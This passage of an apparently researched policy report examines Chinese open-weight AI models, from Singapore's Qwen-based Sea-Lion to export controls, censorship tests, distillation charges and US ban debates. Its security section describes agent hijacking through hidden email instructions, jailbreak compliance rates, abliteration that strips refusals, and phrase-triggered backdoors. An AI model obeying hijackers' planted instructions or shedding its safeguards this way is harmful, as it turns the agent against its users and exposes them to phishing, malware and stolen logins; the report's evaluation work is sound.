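The Qwen version followed in November 2025. Techedt (2025) reported that Alibaba supplied Qwen3-32B, which it had trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and that AI Singapore trained it further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. AI Singapore added only about 0.3% as much data as Alibaba had used, and got a model for the region without paying for the original training.

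Leslie Teo, who directs AI products at AI Singapore, said the aim was to give developers, companies and public institutions AI that was "open, affordable, and locally relevant". The published statements include no direct comparison with Gemma and no explanation of why AI Singapore wanted a second base model, though Qwen's broad language coverage is an obvious attraction.

According to Alibaba Cloud, the resulting model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian language skills. AI Singapore publishes the test's datasets itself, so independent confirmation would be useful. Its *SEA-LION v4* page on Hugging Face shows only about 1,300 downloads for the 32-billion-parameter version, although people may also use the model through hosted services.

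People's Daily presents the Qwen version of Singapore's Sea-Lion as a showcase for Chinese open source and doesn't mention the other versions. The family also includes models based on Gemma and on Apertus, a Swiss open model, so China isn't Singapore's only supplier. Sea-Lion has used four outside foundations across its generations, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*.

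AI Singapore has a good deal of control. It has its own copy of the weights, decides what to train them on, and can reuse its Southeast Asian data with a different base model. Qwen3-32B's Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, so Alibaba can't withdraw permission from users who follow the licence's terms.

AI Singapore has no control over Alibaba's original training or the design of the next Qwen. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a later version that is based on Qwen3.6-27B and also uses Alibaba's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer matters for a regional model because Thai and Burmese are slower and more expensive to process if their words are split into more pieces than English ones. AI Singapore returned to Alibaba for a newer model, which suggests it was satisfied with the first.

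Sea-Lion is good evidence that open weights can give a country more control over its AI, but much weaker evidence about the gap between rich and poor countries. Singapore is one of the world's wealthiest countries, and Microsoft ranks it second in AI use, at 63.4% of working-age people. Many WAICO members lack the engineers, data and money that let Singapore make a free model useful.

### Can Beijing take the models back?

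The US and China have both given other countries reason to worry about losing access to AI. After the US limited foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on the case for Chinese open models as an alternative. But Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences, which would replace one closed American supplier with another.

China began discussing limits of its own a few weeks later. Fortune (2026) reported in July that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. In October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. On 22 October, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them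 abroad, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The account said the controls wouldn't apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or API, but would apply to transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad. The proposal is therefore strictest about the kind of access that makes users most independent. A foreign company that sends its data to DeepSeek's servers would face no new barrier, while one that wanted to run the next DeepSeek model itself might need a Chinese registration.

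Commentators don't expect China to stop releasing open models soon. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was only making clear that it could stop. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) had noted in August that Xi's speech called for openness and then immediately for security and control, and Webster thinks China hasn't yet decided how to balance them. Large releases haven't stopped since the proposal, as Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

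Schaefer argues that the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on the Chinese "stack", the whole chain of technology from chips to applications. A user's dependence varies a great deal with how they access the models.

| What the supplier does | Users of its chatbot or API | Users with a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off foreign customers | Lose the model | Keep the model |
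| Raises its prices | Pay more or leave | Pay nothing extra |
| Stops publishing weights | May still get new models | Keep the old model or switch to another developer's |
| Corrects a fault | Usually get the correction automatically | Have to install a new version or fix it themselves |

A copy of an open model on a user's own server protects that user against almost anything the supplier does later. Beijing can't delete it, and no export rule can disable it. But the copy doesn't improve, and it may fall far behind newer models within a year. The user also still needs chips, which mostly come from American or Chinese companies. And users can't tell from the weights what the developer trained the model on, which is one reason some governments distrust Chinese models.

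Users such as AI Singapore need a steady supply of new open models, though not necessarily Chinese ones. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, AI Singapore could go back to Gemma or Apertus and reuse its own data, but it would have to retrain and might get a weaker result. American developers resumed large open releases in 2026, which makes switching easier. The African users in Microsoft's figures are more exposed, because they use DeepSeek's chatbot and have no copy of the model. A local company could host the published weights for them, but it would need servers and engineers that are hard to find in the countries where China says its models will do the most good.

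## What risks do other governments see, and how have they responded?

Governments' main concerns about Chinese models are political censorship, weak security, data sent to China, and misuse that nobody can stop once the weights are public. Only some of these concerns arise because the models are Chinese. Running the weights on one's own computers largely removes the concern about data. Several governments restricted DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025. The United States debated a ban on Chinese open models in July 2026 but hadn't imposed one by late November.

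| Concern | Chinese company's app or API | Chinese weights on the user's own computers | American open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese political censorship | Yes | Yes, unless retraining removes it | Only if built on a Chinese model |
| Weak security or safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes, to varying degrees |
| Data sent to China | Yes | No | No |
| Misuse after release | The company can block users | Nobody can withdraw the copies | Nobody can withdraw the copies |

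### Censorship in the weights

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so developers train their models to handle political subjects accordingly. A company can also filter answers on its website. A downloaded model doesn't include those filters, but it keeps what it learned in training.

Most of the government evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

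That ratio doesn't show how common such answers are, but a later CAISI test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is more informative. CAISI asked the model questions in four languages and measured the average share of party talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. A company that uses the model in English would therefore see much less of the problem than a Chinese-speaking user abroad.

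The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has an interest in the results. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder reports that in an independent test by NewsGuard, an American company that monitors misinformation, Chinese models repeated or failed to correct pro-Chinese false claims 60% of the time. This measure is broader than CAISI's, because a model can fail to correct a claim without endorsing it.

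The best reply is that users can retrain the model, or use it for work where politics hardly matters, such as fixing software. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it has "substantially retrained" for accuracy and neutrality. But a small company may not have the staff to do this, or to check what problems remain.

### Security and safeguards

CAISI also tested how vulnerable the models were to agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. In jailbreaking, a user rewords a request that the developer has forbidden so that the model answers it.

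NIST reports that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were 12 times more likely to follow hijackers' instructions than agents using American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. R1-0528 also responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

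Later results show that this weakness doesn't affect all Chinese models equally. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers hid publicly known hijacking attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. When an automated system invented new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on wording. It refused most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software when the prompt included no such purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

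Some of the gap with American models comes from how companies deliver them. CAISI tested closed American models with the protections that ordinary customers get, including separate programs that screen requests. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, so the test left out any screening that Z.ai adds to its online service. Anyone who hosts the model, such as a bank, can add filters, but nothing in the download forces a criminal to use them.

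### Data sent to China

When someone uses DeepSeek's app or API, their questions and files go to the company's servers, because the model runs there. According to DeepSeek's early 2025 privacy policy, those servers were in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work.

A downloaded model doesn't send anything to its developer. The weights can't open an internet connection by themselves, and the program that runs them can work offline. If an American cloud company hosts the model, that company receives users' data.

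American businesses rely on this difference. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, Airbnb uses a few Chinese open models, but only through approved providers in the US. Thomson Reuters runs its version of Qwen entirely on its own infrastructure.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China, says risks remain even then. An agent with access to email could still leak data to someone who hijacked it, though the same could happen with an American model. A developer might also train in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, and users would struggle to find it by inspecting the model's billions of numbers. That possibility is a reason for caution, but CAISI's main findings on these models don't include a backdoor.

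### Misuse of models that nobody can recall

Unlike the developer of a closed model, the developer of an open model cannot suspend a user's access or withdraw the model once people have downloaded it. Users can also change the weights to remove a model's tendency to refuse requests, a process known as abliteration. CAISI warns that people can get around the safeguards of any open-weight model they host themselves, which applies to Meta's Llama as much as to Qwen.

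The danger therefore depends mainly on what the model can do. To compare models, CAISI (2026) used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions:

P(model i solves task j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

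By this measure, V4 Pro was about eight months behind when CAISI tested it in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it had matched models only two months old. CAISI's set included tests with private questions, on which open models tend to do worse. But V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. In the 2025 evaluation, an American model had matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost.

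Hacking ability is the most immediate concern. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
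|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full attacks completed, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best two |
| Software flaws turned into full control of a program, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 can therefore, at least occasionally, attack a small, badly defended network on its own once given initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a real one might be much harder to attack.

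The comparison also understates how useful K3 might be to a criminal. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so it may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger model that refuses.

The gap between open and closed models has also narrowed. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Governments and companies now have less time to prepare before abilities that first appeared in closed models become free to download.

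Supporters of open models reply that defenders can use them too. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta made this argument to the White House in July, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The argument is good where defenders can find and fix flaws quickly, but weaker for organisations that take months to update their software.

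### The distillation charge

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of building their models on the output of American ones. In this technique, called distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is legal and common worldwide. However, American companies restrict it in their terms of use.

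In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared subscriptions bought in bulk.

American developers had made similar accusations in February. According to the online law journal Just Security, Anthropic attributed more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

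Some details in the agencies' document can't be right as written. They date DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the source models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model whose licence lets anyone use it freely. These problems are a reason to be cautious about the document's more detailed claims, though they don't clear the companies.

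China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry defended distillation in general but didn't answer the more serious allegation about fake accounts and evasion.

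### How much distillation helps

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, but counting tokens isn't enough to establish that. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B. But good examples of reasoning, used late in training, can matter far out of proportion to their number.

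Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that output from frontier models gives a new model an efficient start in learning to reason but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to these models would be a temporary setback, and worse for independent start-ups than for companies such as ByteDance that have plenty of their own data.

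The release dates limit how much distillation could have contributed to Kimi K3. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is enough time to refine a model with new data, but hardly enough to train one with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch. Fable's output may have improved K3's performance noticeably, but Moonshot must have done most of the training without it.

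In October 2026, Anthropic restricted the editing of conversation history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). If the agencies are right about how much Chinese companies depend on distillation, those companies' next models should fall further behind. But tighter US chip controls took effect a month later, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown.

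### Washington's debate over a ban

US policy supports open models in general while discouraging Chinese ones. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models and instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese systems. That year officials also considered four restrictions, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist
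- warning companies about Chinese developers in an official advisory
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using supply-chain rules against Chinese open models

Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. Creative Collaboration's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a government committee had also approved blacklisting DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

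Adding a company to the Entity List might not have done much to stop downloads, because the list mainly controls what American companies may export to a listed firm. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025, as Luong notes, yet CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face in 2026. Sanctions or a rule for cloud companies would probably affect American users more.

Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban in July 2026. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by The Decoder. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on national security grounds. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made clear in an interview on 23 July that he didn't support a ban, according to Fortune's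 *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

Nvidia and other large companies lobbied against restrictions, fearing that OpenAI and Anthropic would lock in their lead. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had distinguished ordinary distillation, which he called vital to open innovation, from covert, industrial-scale copying. Bessent kept sanctions "on the table" for such copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

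In August the White House completed a framework that lets developers voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The White House doesn't plan to publish the text, so outsiders can't check the exact terms.

Mozilla wrote that, over the summer, Washington "debated a ban and declined it". That is true of a general ban, but pressure on companies has continued. In November the Treasury and Kratsios's office were discussing whether to require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that officials hoped to discourage use without new restrictions, though it was unclear whether the plan had much support. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House homeland security committee,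 have also questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models.

Governments can limit their own agencies' use more easily than they can impose a general ban, because an agency can choose what it buys. Zhou considers procurement restrictions one of Washington's main tools. These restrictions evidently still had gaps in September 2026, when Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

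A general ban would also be hard to enforce. The government could order American hosts to remove a model, but people would still have their copies and could share them privately. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (*Just Security*, 2026) instead proposes making safety tests a condition of selling any model in the US, wherever it comes from. Such tests would address hacking and biological risks more directly than a rule based on nationality, but the government still couldn't recall weights already published abroad.

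### Responses outside the United States

Other governments acted earlier, mostly against DeepSeek's app and online service. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. On 4 February Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued Direction 001-2025, which required government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. Later that month, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced that DeepSeek had suspended new downloads of its app while it dealt with privacy problems.

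The Italian and South Korean measures concern personal data that DeepSeek collects, so they don't affect a hospital in Milan that runs R1 on its own servers. Australia's measure is worded more broadly but applies only to government systems. Britain has concentrated on testing. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the US has also told its diplomats to raise distillation with other governments and seek support for its position.

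Chinese authorities recognise some of the same dangers. In September 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that a security flaw in a base model can spread to models built on it. The internet regulator raised the risks of open-source models again a year later. But the framework is guidance, and the 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, not weights that people run abroad.

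Developers therefore still have considerable discretion. Z.ai, for example, gave itself two weeks to test and strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards before publishing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But anyone who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards.
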